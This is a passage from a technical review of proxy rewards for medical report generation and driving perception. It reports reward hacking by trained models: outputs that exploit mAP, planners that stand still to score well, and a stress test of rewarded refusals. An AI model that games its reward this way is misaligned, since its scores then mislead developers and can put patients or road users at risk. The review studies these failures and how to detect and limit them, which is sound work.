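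A metric's agreement with radiologists only partly determines how well it works as a reward. In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) trained on BLEU-4, which counts sequences of up to four words, and reported better CheXpert and RadGraph scores than earlier methods. But they also used RadGraph F1 to choose which version of the model to keep, so that score isn't a fully independent check. They chose BLEU-4 because it had low variance and tended to move in the same direction as clinical measures. A reward based on CheXpert's labels would probably be coarser, because many drafts for the same image have identical labels, whereas BLEU varies gradually with the wording.

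Microsoft's UniRG-CXR uses a broader mixture. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, first trained it by imitation on data covering more than 560,000 studies. They then applied GRPO in two steps. The reward in the first step follows RadCliQ's weights:

$$r_1 = 0.370 \times \text{BERTScore} + 0.253 \times \text{label similarity} + 0.377 \times \text{RadGraph F1}$$

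Label similarity compares the CheXbert labels of the two reports. The second step keeps these rewards and adds 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number of errors found by CheXprompt, a grader based on a large language model. It also adds a KL penalty, to keep the model from overoptimising for that grader. Correcting an error raises the new term more when the report has fewer errors. Correcting the only error adds 0.25, but correcting one of five adds less than 0.02.

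Removing the KL penalty lowered the team's main measure, the inverse of RadCliQ, by 2.4%. Also combining the two steps into one lowered it by 4.9%, and using a single reward in one step lowered it by 11.4%. These tests show that the design is good at raising this measure, which most of the reward was built to do. The error counts are more informative. They fell steadily during training when the reward included CheXprompt and fluctuated without a consistent fall when it didn't, though CheXprompt also counted the errors.

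Other developers have changed what the reward compares. *SDR* (2026) treats a report as an unordered set of findings, since two radiologists can list the same findings in a different order. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the model's reasoning as well as its report. When the reward covered only the location of findings, the model placed them well but repeated them. Rewarding only their content made the model attach correct findings to the wrong regions and perform worse than with no reward, so the method rewards both location and content.

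### Does agreement survive training on the grader?

Most agreement studies use reports from models that were not trained on the grader being tested. As the previous section explained, a grader that agrees with radiologists on these reports can stop agreeing once training has made unusual outputs common. For example, it can agree well on reports that rarely repeat themselves and still fail on repetitive ones such as CheXagent's 140-word reports.

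Gundersen and colleagues found evidence on both sides. They used RadCliQ, where lower is better, to train RadVLM and Qwen3-VL, a general model that had not had their radiology training. The last column shows the unweighted average of CheXbert F1 across findings.

| Model | RadCliQ | GREEN | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 1.67 | 21.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-VL after reward training | 1.05 | 25.8 | 22.3 |
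| RadVLM, imitation only | 1.14 | 29.1 | 30.5 |
| RadVLM after reward training | 0.86 | 32.7 | 33.4 |

Reward training improved every score for both models, including GREEN, which was not part of the reward. But the second and third rows show how training can distort a metric. The tuned general model has a better RadCliQ than the radiology model trained by imitation, although it is clearly worse on the other two scores. It seems to have learned how a report should read faster than it learned to recognise disease.

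Evaluation by radiologists is rarer. For UniRG-CXR, four radiologists from the United States, Canada and India, who could see the X-rays, spent three months rating reports from four models. The table shows their ratings beside the inverse of RadCliQ, an automatic score, so higher is better. The automatic scores come from a different dataset, so the comparison is approximate.

| Model | Inverse RadCliQ | Radiologists' rating (1–5) | Errors per report |
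|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 2.01 | 3.92 | 2.49 |
| MedVersa | 1.48 | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| MedGemma | 1.48 | 3.41 | 3.33 |
| GPT-5 | 1.12 | 3.77 | 2.58 |

RadCliQ and the radiologists both rank UniRG-CXR first, but RadCliQ ranks GPT-5 last, while the radiologists rank it a close second. GPT-5 is a general model from 2025 and probably doesn't phrase its reports the way these hospitals do. That would make its reports less similar to the references, but no less useful to someone looking at the X-ray. UniRG-CXR had a clearer lead in factual accuracy, scoring 4.32 to GPT-5's 3.77. It made 0.29 clinically significant false statements per report, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5, but still left out 0.88 significant findings per report, while GPT-5 left out 0.98.

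The ratings support the claim that UniRG-CXR writes better reports than the other three models. They don't show how much of the advantage comes from reinforcement learning, because the radiologists didn't rate the same model before that stage. They also don't show whether RadCliQ still ranks individual reports correctly after a model has been trained to score well on it.

### What an average can hide

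Most chest X-ray reports contain many statements that something is normal, and getting these right can give a draft a high score despite a serious mistake. A draft that misses a collapsed lung has a GREEN score of 0.80 if it correctly reports four other findings, 0.90 if it correctly reports nine, and 0.95 if it correctly reports nineteen, even though the patient is in the same danger each time.

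Averaging over patients makes the mistake even harder to see. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung and every report covers ten findings. A model that misses all 20 cases but makes no other errors scores 0.90 on those reports and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.998.

Real results show a similar effect. Hein and colleagues list CheXagent-2's F1 for each finding before and after training on pairs chosen by BERTScore:

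| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 findings, counted together | 57.8 | 59.7 |
| All 14 findings, weighted equally | 44.6 | 43.0 |
| Pleural effusion | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Pneumothorax | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Lung lesion | 24.4 | 16.6 |
| Pneumonia | 28.4 | 6.6 |

F1 for pneumonia fell by three quarters while the micro-averaged F1 rose. The micro average pools the labels for all findings, so common findings dominate it. The macro average, which weights each finding equally, fell by only 1.6 points. In another run, which trained the older CheXagent with GREEN and DPO, F1 for pneumothorax fell from 44.4 to 41.6 while the overall CheXbert average rose from 47.9 to 51.4. Each result comes from a single training run, and scores for rare findings are noisy, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

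A grader can reduce the problem by giving dangerous errors more weight. *CRIMSON* (2026) does this, and on 50 cases from ReXVal, its severity-weighted error counts matched radiologists' counts of significant errors better than its unweighted counts did. But someone has to choose the weights, as with false alarms in detection. The radiologists in *RadMatch* often disagreed about whether an error was significant, so they would probably find it even harder to agree on exact weights.

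## Does a better perception score make a vehicle safer?

A better detection score usually accompanies better driving, at least in simulation, but a detector with a higher score can still be more dangerous. mAP counts every object of a class equally, wherever it is. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) points out that missing a parked car far in the distance lowers a detector's mAP as much as missing a car that brakes right in front of the vehicle. Similarly, a detector that always reports a phantom object directly ahead gets roughly the same mAP as one that always reports it 30 metres behind the vehicle.

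Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian crossing 10 metres ahead. Nine more pedestrians stand on the pavement 40 metres away. Detector A finds all nine on the pavement but misses the one crossing. Detector B finds the one crossing and six of the others. Neither raises a false alarm, so precision is 1 throughout and average precision equals recall, which is 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B.

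A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 metres to stop from this speed. With detector B, it can stop in time if it starts braking within 0.37 seconds. With detector A, it reaches the pedestrian after one second without having braked.

This example is a single scene. Over thousands of scenes, a detector that finds more of the distant pedestrians will probably also find more of the near ones, so only experiments can show how often the two rankings conflict.

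### Scores that take the consequences into account

One widely used alternative is the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which comes with nuScenes, a set of 1,000 annotated driving scenes from Boston and Singapore:

$$NDS = \frac{1}{2}\left[mAP + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-\min(1, e_i)\big)\right]$$

The e terms are average errors in properties such as position, size, heading and speed, measured only on objects that the detector found. NDS matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU, so a small error in position doesn't turn a detected pedestrian into a miss. But NDS doesn't depend on which objects the detector misses. When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, NDS was about the same whether the missing vehicles were near or far, fast or slow.

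A simple remedy is to weight each object by 1/d, where d is its distance from the car. In the example, the crossing pedestrian has a weight of 0.1 and each of the others 0.025. Detector A then finds 69% of the total weight and detector B 77%, so B now ranks higher. Distance is a crude measure of danger, though, because a pedestrian 10 metres behind the car counts as much as one 10 metres ahead.

Time-to-collision accounts for movement by dividing the gap between two road users by the speed at which they approach each other. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the classical measures of traffic safety. It is one second for the crossing pedestrian and ten seconds for a car 10 metres ahead moving at 9 metres per second. The calculation assumes that everyone keeps moving as before, so it gives no weight to a child about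 to run into the road until she does.

Philion and colleagues instead measure how an error changes a planner's output. They trained a network on about 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will go, given the map and the objects around it over the previous two seconds. For every quarter of a second up to four seconds ahead, the network gives a probability for each square of a 0.3-metre grid. It makes this prediction once from the annotated objects o* and once from the detector's output A(s). The planning KL divergence (PKL) adds up the differences between the two predictions:

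$$PKL = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\Big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\;\Big\|\;p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(s))\Big)$$

A perfect detector scores 0. Suppose that, with its output, the planner gives a 90% chance that the car has stopped before the crossing pedestrian at one future moment and a 10% chance that it has driven on. Detector A's output reverses these probabilities, and the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or 1.76. With detector B's output, the chance of stopping is still 88%, and the divergence is 0.002.

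| Score | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| NDS, if every reported box is perfect | 0.95 | 0.85 | A |
| Average precision weighted by 1/d | 0.69 | 0.77 | B |
| PKL at one moment (lower is better) | 1.76 | 0.002 | B |

PKL needs annotated objects and recorded human driving but no preference labels. Philion and colleagues did use human judgements to test it. They created 75 scenes with artificial detection errors that PKL and NDS ranked differently, and asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers which errors were more dangerous. PKL's ranking matched 79% of the 730 responses. This supports the claim that PKL matches people's intuitions about danger, but it isn't evidence about crashes. Some workers' comments also suggest that they hadn't understood the task.

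### What a planner-based score can miss

PKL depends heavily on the planner and the situation. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compares PKL and mAP for three detectors on nuScenes and finds that they agree overall but differ in dense traffic, at intersections, at high speed, in rain and at night. For one detector, MEGVII, mAP barely changed between a stationary car (0.49) and one moving in the lowest speed range (0.51), while PKL rose tenfold, from 0.13 to 1.35. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a missed object matters less when the car isn't moving. But the planner also has no navigation goal, so at an intersection it may be uncertain whether the car will turn left or right, and that uncertainty affects the score.

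The result also depends on how developers summarise the scores from different scenes. According to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), they calculate PKL for each sample and then take the mean and median. If a detector makes a dangerous error in one scene out of a hundred, the median hardly changes.

An error may also bring a planner close to a bad decision without changing its route. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes a score called TIP, which measures changes in the planner's internal costs as well as its decisions. In one example, false objects near the car changed those costs sharply but barely changed PKL. The argument for counting such an error, even if it did no harm in that scene, is that it might change the decision in a slightly different one.

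PKL also has the opposite weakness, because it penalises any change of plan, even a safe one. If a false alarm makes the planner slow down on an empty road, PKL rises even though nobody is in danger. PKL was designed for evaluation, and a detector trained on it might stop reporting objects that this particular planner ignores. Philion and colleagues give an example in which false pedestrians on the pavement didn't hurt the score while the car waited at a traffic light, although a robotaxi would need to know who is standing there.

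### Do detection scores predict driving?

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested this directly in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained eight detector designs that work from laser scans and saved a version of each after 36 and 72 hours of training, giving 16 detectors. They put each detector into the same simulated car, with the same tracking software and planner, and had the car drive 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic.

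The driving score combines penalties for collisions and traffic violations with the share of the route that the car completes. Schreier and colleagues also counted collisions separately. The table shows the absolute correlation of each detection score with the driving score and with collisions, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| Detection score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
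|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement of the plan | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The two displacement scores are the distance in metres, either on average or at the end, between the path a planner produces from the true objects and the path it produces from the detected ones. They did worse than average precision on both measures. This may be because they don't reflect the direction of the error. A plan that stops two metres too early scores the same as one that stops two metres too late, but only the second may hit someone. Schreier and colleagues didn't test PKL itself, which compares probabilities instead of single paths.

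Weighting average precision by 1/d raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, the highest in the study, but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours cautious cars, which have fewer collisions but complete less of the route. The best detection score therefore depends on whether a developer wants to predict safety alone or both safety and progress.

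The exact ranking of the metrics is uncertain because there were only 16 detectors. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with driving score is 0.62 to 0.95 for NDS and 0.47 to 0.92 for average displacement. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since half of the detectors are less trained versions of the other half. Including weaker versions also widens the range of quality, which tends to raise correlations. Among several good detectors with similar scores, average precision might be a much weaker predictor of which one leads to the best driving.

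The broad result, that better detection went with better driving, is more secure. It is also useful, because calculating the detection scores took about four minutes per model, while the driving test took three days. But all the results come from one simulator and one planner, and none of the detectors was tuned by reinforcement learning on the scores in the table. A correlation can disappear once training optimises for the score, as in the earlier example with rare false alarms.

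No later study seems to have repeated the comparison with other planners or on real roads. Research on related questions gives mixed results. Schreier and colleagues cite experiments in CARLA and in nuPlan, another simulator, that found little or no correlation between how accurately a model predicts recorded driving and how well it drives. They also cite a study that concluded recorded data can't be used to test the safety of steering, and a replication with better methods that found a closer relationship. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021), planner performance differed clearly between perception models that fitted the training data about equally well.

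### Taking the reward from driving itself

Another approach rewards the result of the drive instead of the detection score. This requires closed-loop training, in which the model's outputs move the car and determine what it encounters next. In open-loop training, developers compare each output with a recording, so a mistake doesn't change what the model encounters next.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a common failure of open-loop imitation. In most recorded driving, a car's current speed predicts its future speed well. A model can therefore predict accurately by keeping its current speed, but then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. This behaviour barely lowers a score based on recorded driving, but it leads to a collision in closed-loop driving.

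NVIDIA offers a tool called AlpaGym for closed-loop training. A model drives through scenes in a simulator, AlpaSim, a program scores each drive, and GRPO makes the better drives more likely. The company's guide suggests starting with a simple reward:

$$r = \text{progress} - 10 \times \text{collision} - 5 \times \text{off-road} - 0.01 \times \text{distance from the recorded path}$$

The guide advises developers to add terms to the reward when they see particular failures in the simulator's videos and metrics, and it leaves evaluation on new scenes to them. The reward needs no preference labels, but its last term compares the drive with a recorded one, which serves as a reference answer.

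The weights determine how much progress offsets a collision. If completing a scene counts as a progress of 1, a model that completes it but has a collision with probability p gets an average reward of 1 − 10p, leaving aside the small last term. Driving therefore scores higher than standing still whenever p is below 10%, but a 10% risk of collision would be absurd on a public road. As with false alarms in detection, the right weight depends on the use and can't be derived from the formula.

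Rewarding the model for how the drive goes solves the problem of the distant parked car, because an error that doesn't affect the drive doesn't lower the reward. But this reward gives much less information about perception. If the car hits a pedestrian, the reward is the same whether the model failed to detect her or detected her and misjudged her speed. The model may need many drives to learn which part of its processing to change.

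### Learning to predict a simulator's score

A cheaper method scores a planned path without letting the car see the consequences. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, moves a simulated car along the planned path for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which *DriveSuprim* (2025) gives as

$$PDMS = \prod_{m} s_m \times \frac{\sum_{k} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

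The first part of the score multiplies penalties for collisions and for leaving the drivable area. The second is a weighted average of progress, time-to-collision and comfort, with weights of 5, 5 and 2. A collision can therefore reduce the whole score to zero, even if the ride is comfortable.

*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to train a planner called DrivoR. One network proposes 64 paths from camera images, and a second predicts how the simulator would score each path on six aspects of driving, such as collisions and comfort. The car takes the path with the highest predicted total. The first network learns by imitating human drivers, so this isn't reinforcement learning, but the predicted score serves as a reward when the car chooses a path. PDMS was 80.1 with a single path and 90.0 with 64. The system needs no boxes drawn around objects in the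 camera images, although the simulator needs a record of where the other road users were.

*DriveReward* (2026) uses such a prediction for reinforcement learning. A VLM with 1 billion parameters estimates the PDMS, which is itself a simulator's estimate of good driving, and the planner learns using the VLM's estimate as its reward.

### Separating perception from action

Closed-loop training with realistic images is slow because the simulator has to draw every frame. *DriveZero* (2026), a report by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, avoids this by training perception and action separately.

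The perception model learns to reproduce the internal features of four existing vision models. They include SAM, which outlines objects, and Depth Anything V2, which estimates distances. This stage uses raw images only, with no boxes, masks or measured depths, though the existing models may have learned from annotations themselves. The action model never sees an image. It receives the positions of other road users, the map and the traffic lights as numbers, and learns by driving in up to 196,608 simulated scenes at once. Its reward at each step is

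$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\left(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\right)$$

Here h is a penalty for a serious event, d is 1 if that event ends the drive, and g is a bonus of 0.5 for reaching a goal. The six q values, each between 0 and 1, are scores for qualities such as comfort, speed and time-to-collision. Because the formula multiplies them, a zero on any one makes the product zero. If all six are 0.9, the product is 0.53.

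A collision has a penalty of 1 point, while leaving the road has a base penalty of 2 points that varies with speed. At the base value, a car that can avoid a pedestrian only by swerving off the road would lose fewer points by hitting the pedestrian. This risk follows from the formula, but the report doesn't describe such a case.

In the last stage, a camera-based planner starts from the perception model and learns to imitate the action model's paths. The team calls this driving without human demonstrations, which is accurate for the paths, but the simulated scenes still start from recorded drives, with reference data on where every road user was.

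Replacing human paths with the action model's didn't improve PDMS, which went from 93.9 to 93.6. It rose to 94.4 when the developers also had the action model generate paths to other destinations from the same starting point, which no recording could provide. Replacing the perception model with DINOv3, one of the four models it had learned from, reduced PDMS from 94.4 to 93.9. The developers evaluated the perception model only through driving, so these results don't show whether it would also score better as a detector.

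### Turning safety rules into comparisons

Tian and colleagues use driving rules to produce training labels. Their system, DRiF, predicts a risk for each location on a map of the car's surroundings. The risk at a street corner has no correct numerical value, so each label indicates only which of two locations is riskier.

A program samples 300 locations per frame and sorts them into three classes. The riskiest are those where the car and another road user would be at the same time. Next come places where their paths cross at different times, and then places that another road user will occupy. A location in a riskier class always ranks higher, and a more detailed score decides between locations in the same class. For each pair, training minimises

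$$L = \max\big(0,\ \gamma - y\,(r_i - r_j)\big)$$

where r is the predicted risk, y is 1 if location i is riskier and −1 if location j is, and γ is a margin. With γ = 1, a prediction of 0.3 for a likely collision point and 0.8 for an empty lane gives a loss of 1.5. Raising the first prediction to 2 reduces the loss to 0.

These labels resemble preference labels, but a program produces them, and they compare places in a scene instead of a model's outputs. DRiF also learns from map labels, object labels and an expert's driving. A simulator provides all of these exactly, so nobody has to annotate them by hand.

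Tian and colleagues tested the planner on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes in CARLA, and compared it with TF++, the strongest of the earlier planners they tested:

| Planner | Driving score | Routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| TF++, one frame | 84.4 | 20.5% |
| DRiF, one frame | 85.2 | 25.5% |
| TF++, four frames | 85.7 | 22.7% |
| DRiF, four frames | 88.8 | 15.9% |

With four frames of input, DRiF had a higher driving score than TF++ and collided on fewer routes. With one frame, DRiF still had the higher driving score but collided on 56 routes, compared with 45 for TF++, so a developer choosing by driving score would have picked the model that collided on more routes.

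Training the system on comparisons worked better than training it to predict the rules' risk scores directly, which gave a driving score of 85.4. Removing the risk labels reduced the driving score to 62.4, but this drop probably overstates their value, because TF++ reaches 85.7 without them. The paper describes the three risk classes as a simplified proof of concept that doesn't yet cover real traffic.

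### The simulator's score is also a proxy

A driving score is closer to the true objective than mAP, but a planner can still get a high score in the wrong way, most simply by not driving. A stationary car rarely hits anything, and with the PDMS weights it scores (5 + 2)/12, or 0.58, from time-to-collision and comfort alone. A planner that can't assess the road ahead would therefore score higher by standing still whenever it predicts a more than 42% chance of a collision.

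*Driving on Memory* (2026) reports this behaviour in versions of DrivoR that drive without cameras. On Bench2Drive, their predicted scores were often higher for paths on which the car never started moving. Choosing paths by progress alone raised the driving score from 0.5 to 11.6 for one version and from 26.6 to 34.7 for another. The same change didn't help the version with cameras, presumably because it could already detect when it was safe to go.

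DriveZero shows how a high total can hide weaker safety scores. The team reports that a version with extra simulated training data is the first camera-based system to beat the human driver on NAVSIM:

| Driver | No collision | Stays on the road | Time-to-collision | Comfort | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero, extra data | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

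"Surpassing the human driver" here means faster progress, since the model's lead comes entirely from progress and all three of its safety scores are lower than the human's. The lower scores don't prove that the model is more dangerous than a person. The human's perfect scores were almost guaranteed because the recorded traffic had already reacted to that driver.

Some dangerous behaviour doesn't affect the score. DriveZero's action model gets no penalty for running a red light, and the nuPlan score, as described in the report, has no traffic-light term either. In a smaller training run, a model that could see the lights but got no reward for obeying them had a violation rate of 3.88%, counting only scenes where the human driver had complied. It still scored 94.3 out of 100 on one of the nuPlan tests.

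The behaviour of simulated traffic also affects the score. In the nuPlan simulator, a human driver's recorded path scores 93.5 on one set of scenes when the other cars replay their recorded movements. When the other cars instead react using a simple car-following rule, the same path, which can't adjust to their new movements, scores 80.3.

### Different benchmarks, different winners

The second version of NAVSIM adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping to its score, called EPDMS. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), this version tests each planner twice, once from the recorded position and once from a shifted position that requires the car to recover. HUGSIM is a fully closed-loop benchmark in which the planner drives through realistic reconstructions of real streets. Its HD-Score combines the distance covered with safety and comfort. The results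 below come from *DriveZero* and from Kirby and colleagues, and a dash means that neither source reports a result.

| Planner | PDMS | EPDMS | HD-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | – | 32.7 |
| LTF | 83.8 | 25.1 | 23.7 |
| PDM-Closed, given the true objects | 89.1 | 56.6 | – |
| DrivoR, extra data | 94.6 | 54.6 | 38.1 |
| DriveZero | 94.8 | 51.5 | 39.4 |
| DriveZero, extra data | 95.3 | 57.1 | 46.6 |

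UniAD and LTF are almost equal on PDMS, but UniAD does much better in the closed loop. PDM-Closed, a planner based on hand-written rules, is more than five points behind DrivoR on PDMS but two points ahead on EPDMS. The columns use different scales and scenes, so the drop from 95.3 to 46.6 doesn't measure how much worse the best model drives in a closed loop. Its route completion is easier to interpret, and it finished only 54.5% of each HUGSIM route on average.

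Kirby and colleagues found that one change to training can raise one score and lower another. When they trained DrivoR to also propose longer, faster paths, PDMS rose from 90.0 to 90.6 while EPDMS fell from 39.4 to 37.8. Longer training had the same effect, so they trained for 25 epochs (passes through the data) for the first benchmark and 10 for the second. The EPDMS results are noisy because they come from only seven scenes, but a plausible explanation is that PDMS rewards progress, while a car that starts from an awkward position needs caution.

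Such tuning makes it harder to tell what a high score means. KE:SAI observes that earlier fully open driving models either use a single benchmark or need separately tuned weights for each one. It trained one 68-million-parameter model and tested it unchanged on six benchmarks. The model learned only by imitation, but it did better in AlpaSim than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, the 10-billion-parameter model that the AlpaGym guide starts from. This comparison shows that size and complexity don't guarantee better driving in a simulator, though it doesn't test closed-loop training.

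A benchmark's code can also be wrong. Kirby and colleagues found inconsistent limits on acceleration in HUGSIM's comfort score and an error in how it calculated the heading of planned paths. They corrected both and ran the earlier planners again, because results from the old and new code weren't comparable. A planner trained on the faulty score could have learned to exploit the error, much as Shen and colleagues' model learned to exploit COCO's evaluation code.

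### Has a proxy caused an accident?

No public investigation appears to have traced a road accident to a perception model's training on a proxy reward. This is weak evidence that such accidents don't happen, because outsiders would find it hard to establish the cause. An investigator would need to know what reward the developers used and whether a model trained differently would have recognised, for example, a pedestrian that this one missed. KE:SAI notes that the weights of driving models have traditionally been private, and that NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1's weights but not its training data or recipe. Most crashes also involve several causes, such as a late warning or an inattentive driver.

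The demonstrated driving failures come from simulators and recorded data. Planners stood still, ran red lights, or collided more often than another planner with a lower driving score. Depth models trained on video have placed moving cars at infinite distance, but this perception error is not evidence of a crash.

The claim that a vehicle using a detector with a higher mAP would injure more people on real roads is an inference. The crossing-pedestrian example shows that this could happen, but the CARLA results suggest that it usually doesn't. There is still little evidence from real traffic. Xiaomi's team has run its action model on a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded city road, but a demonstration can't establish how often a car would crash.

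## How can a proxy reward be checked before anyone relies on it?

A developer can catch some of the failures described above before training starts. Others appear only during training or when people examine the outputs afterwards.

### Scoring bad outputs before training

The easiest check is to write deliberately bad outputs and see how the reward scores them. Suppose a photograph shows three cyclists, and the prompt asks for cyclists, traffic cones and buses. The table shows how seven outputs score on four rewards: mAP calculated on the single image, the repaired version of mAP from Shen and colleagues, the count of missed and false objects that Chaybouti and colleagues use, and the recall reward of Pinto and colleagues. The scores assume that correct boxes fit perfectly, that repeated boxes come last, and that no cyclist fills half the image.

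| Output | mAP | Repaired mAP | −(missed + 0.3 × false) | Recall reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct boxes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Three correct boxes, an invented cone and an invented bus | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 3 |
| Three correct boxes, each listed twice | 1 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 2.1 |
| Two correct boxes | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1 | 2 |
| Two correct boxes and an invented cone | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1.3 | 2 |
| One box around the whole image | 0 | 0 | −3.3 | 0 |
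| No boxes | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Plain mAP and the recall reward both give the maximum score to the output that names every category. The repaired mAP penalises that output but, like the other two, doesn't penalise the invented cone when a cyclist is missing. Only the count of missed and false objects distinguishes all seven outputs, although it ignores how closely the boxes fit. The box around the whole image scores badly here but would score well under the coverage reward in *MedForge*.

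The developer should repeat the test on a photograph that contains none of the requested objects. Shen and colleagues prompt the model to answer "None" here, but their formula then divides zero by zero, so the program needs a separate rule for this answer. Under the count, "None" scores 0, the best possible score, and each invented object subtracts 0.3.

Handwritten tests can find only the exploits that someone thinks of. To look for others, a developer can sample a few hundred outputs from the untuned model and inspect those with the highest rewards, since training will make such outputs more common. A short training run on a small model may reveal more exploits, but it won't predict how often a larger model will exploit the same flaw. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* describes a stress test that heavily rewarded one stock refusal. With the DAPO algorithm, the hacking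 rate was 67.2% for a model with 2 billion parameters and 45.5% for one with 8 billion.

### Tracking what training doesn't reward

During training, the developer needs at least one measure that isn't part of the reward. Shen and colleagues tested their object-finding model on RefCOCOg, which resembles its training data, and on LISA-Grounding, which requires the model to reason about a description, such as working out which footballer is the goalkeeper.

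| Training steps | Reward training: RefCOCOg | Reward training: LISA-Grounding | Imitation: RefCOCOg | Imitation: LISA-Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.05 | 56.51 | 86.05 | 56.51 |
| 200 | 85.05 | 61.27 | 85.95 | 56.51 |
| 400 | 85.65 | 62.60 | 85.60 | 55.18 |
| 600 | 87.10 | 63.14 | 85.95 | 54.82 |

The RefCOCOg score alone would have been misleading in both cases. It barely changed during imitation training, even though the model got worse on the unfamiliar questions. After 200 steps of reward training, it had fallen by one point, while the LISA-Grounding score had risen by almost five.

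Simple counts can also reveal problems. When Chaybouti and colleagues trained their model by imitation on crowded scenes, its F1 on such scenes rose. But the share of masks that largely repeated another mask also rose, from 35.1% to 46.4% before any near-identical centres were removed, and the time per crowded image rose from 39.6 to 55.8 seconds. With reward training instead, 3.2% of masks were repeats and each crowded image took 33.6 seconds.

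Output length is a useful warning sign but hard to interpret on its own. In Shen and colleagues' work, outputs grew because the model was exploiting the reward, but a detector that used to stop too early on crowded images needs to produce longer outputs. The developer can tell the two cases apart by comparing the number of predicted boxes with the number of annotated objects, which works best when done separately for empty, sparse and crowded images. Without empty images, the developer could miss the kind of damage that F1 did not show in Falcon Perception-HD.

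*Multimodal Reward Hacking* also recommends monitoring newly rewarded failures, which are bad outputs whose reward has risen since the start of training. A developer can save the starting model's outputs on a few hundred fixed images, find the images where a later version earns more reward, and have an oracle or a person judge the new outputs. In one of the paper's runs with the smallest model, the reward kept rising while the oracle's average score ended 0.98 points lower on a ten-point scale. The team also counted refusals of at most 20 tokens. This count needs no oracle, so a developer can run it at every checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

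### Limiting how far the model moves

The results on KL penalties look contradictory. Shen and colleagues saw the sharpest growth in output length when they trained on average precision without a penalty. Chaybouti and colleagues added a penalty and found no consistent improvement in reward. *GuirlVG* (2025), in which a VLM learns to point to the right element on a screen, reports clear gains from adjusting the penalty's weight β.

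The two results mostly don't conflict, because the teams measured different things. A KL penalty limits how far a model pursues the reward, so it may prevent hacking even if it doesn't raise the reward. Chaybouti and colleagues' reward also had fewer gaps to exploit. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the penalty reduced the growth in output length, but the model trained on plain average precision still produced outputs that were too long. Repairing the reward worked better than adding the penalty, since the repaired reward kept outputs short with no penalty at all (β = 0).

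A strong penalty can also do harm. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of verifiable rewards that isn't specific to vision, raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. According to the paper, the penalty pulls the model back towards its original mixture of right and wrong ways to earn the reward. This helps only if training would otherwise have produced a worse mixture.

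The formula for the best model under a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/β), shows why. Suppose 50% of a model's outputs get a reward of 0, 45% get a reward of 1 by doing the task as intended, and 5% get the same reward through an exploit. With β = 0.5, the shares become 12%, 79% and 9%. Both kinds of rewarded output grow by the same factor, so a weaker penalty (a smaller β) would bring the exploit's share closer to 10% but never above it, and no penalty strength would remove the exploit. If the exploit's reward were even slightly higher, its share would grow relative to that of the intended outputs as β fell.

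*GuirlVG* multiplies the penalty weight β for each output by the output's reward as a fraction of the maximum. With β = 0.04 and a maximum reward of 2, an output with a reward of 2 gets the full weight of 0.04, and one with a reward of 0.5 gets 0.01. The paper reports its best results with this method. But the weight depends only on the size of the reward, so an excellent answer is restrained as strongly as one that exploits the reward function and gets the same reward.

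*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes GARDO, a method for image generators that penalises outputs where the reward model is uncertain, because models often get inflated scores there. A fixed rule such as IoU provides no such estimate. Another image-generation method, DDRL, penalises the model for giving low probability to real data, which keeps it from forgetting what it learned earlier. A detector's developers could try something similar by mixing some imitation learning on annotated images into the reward training.

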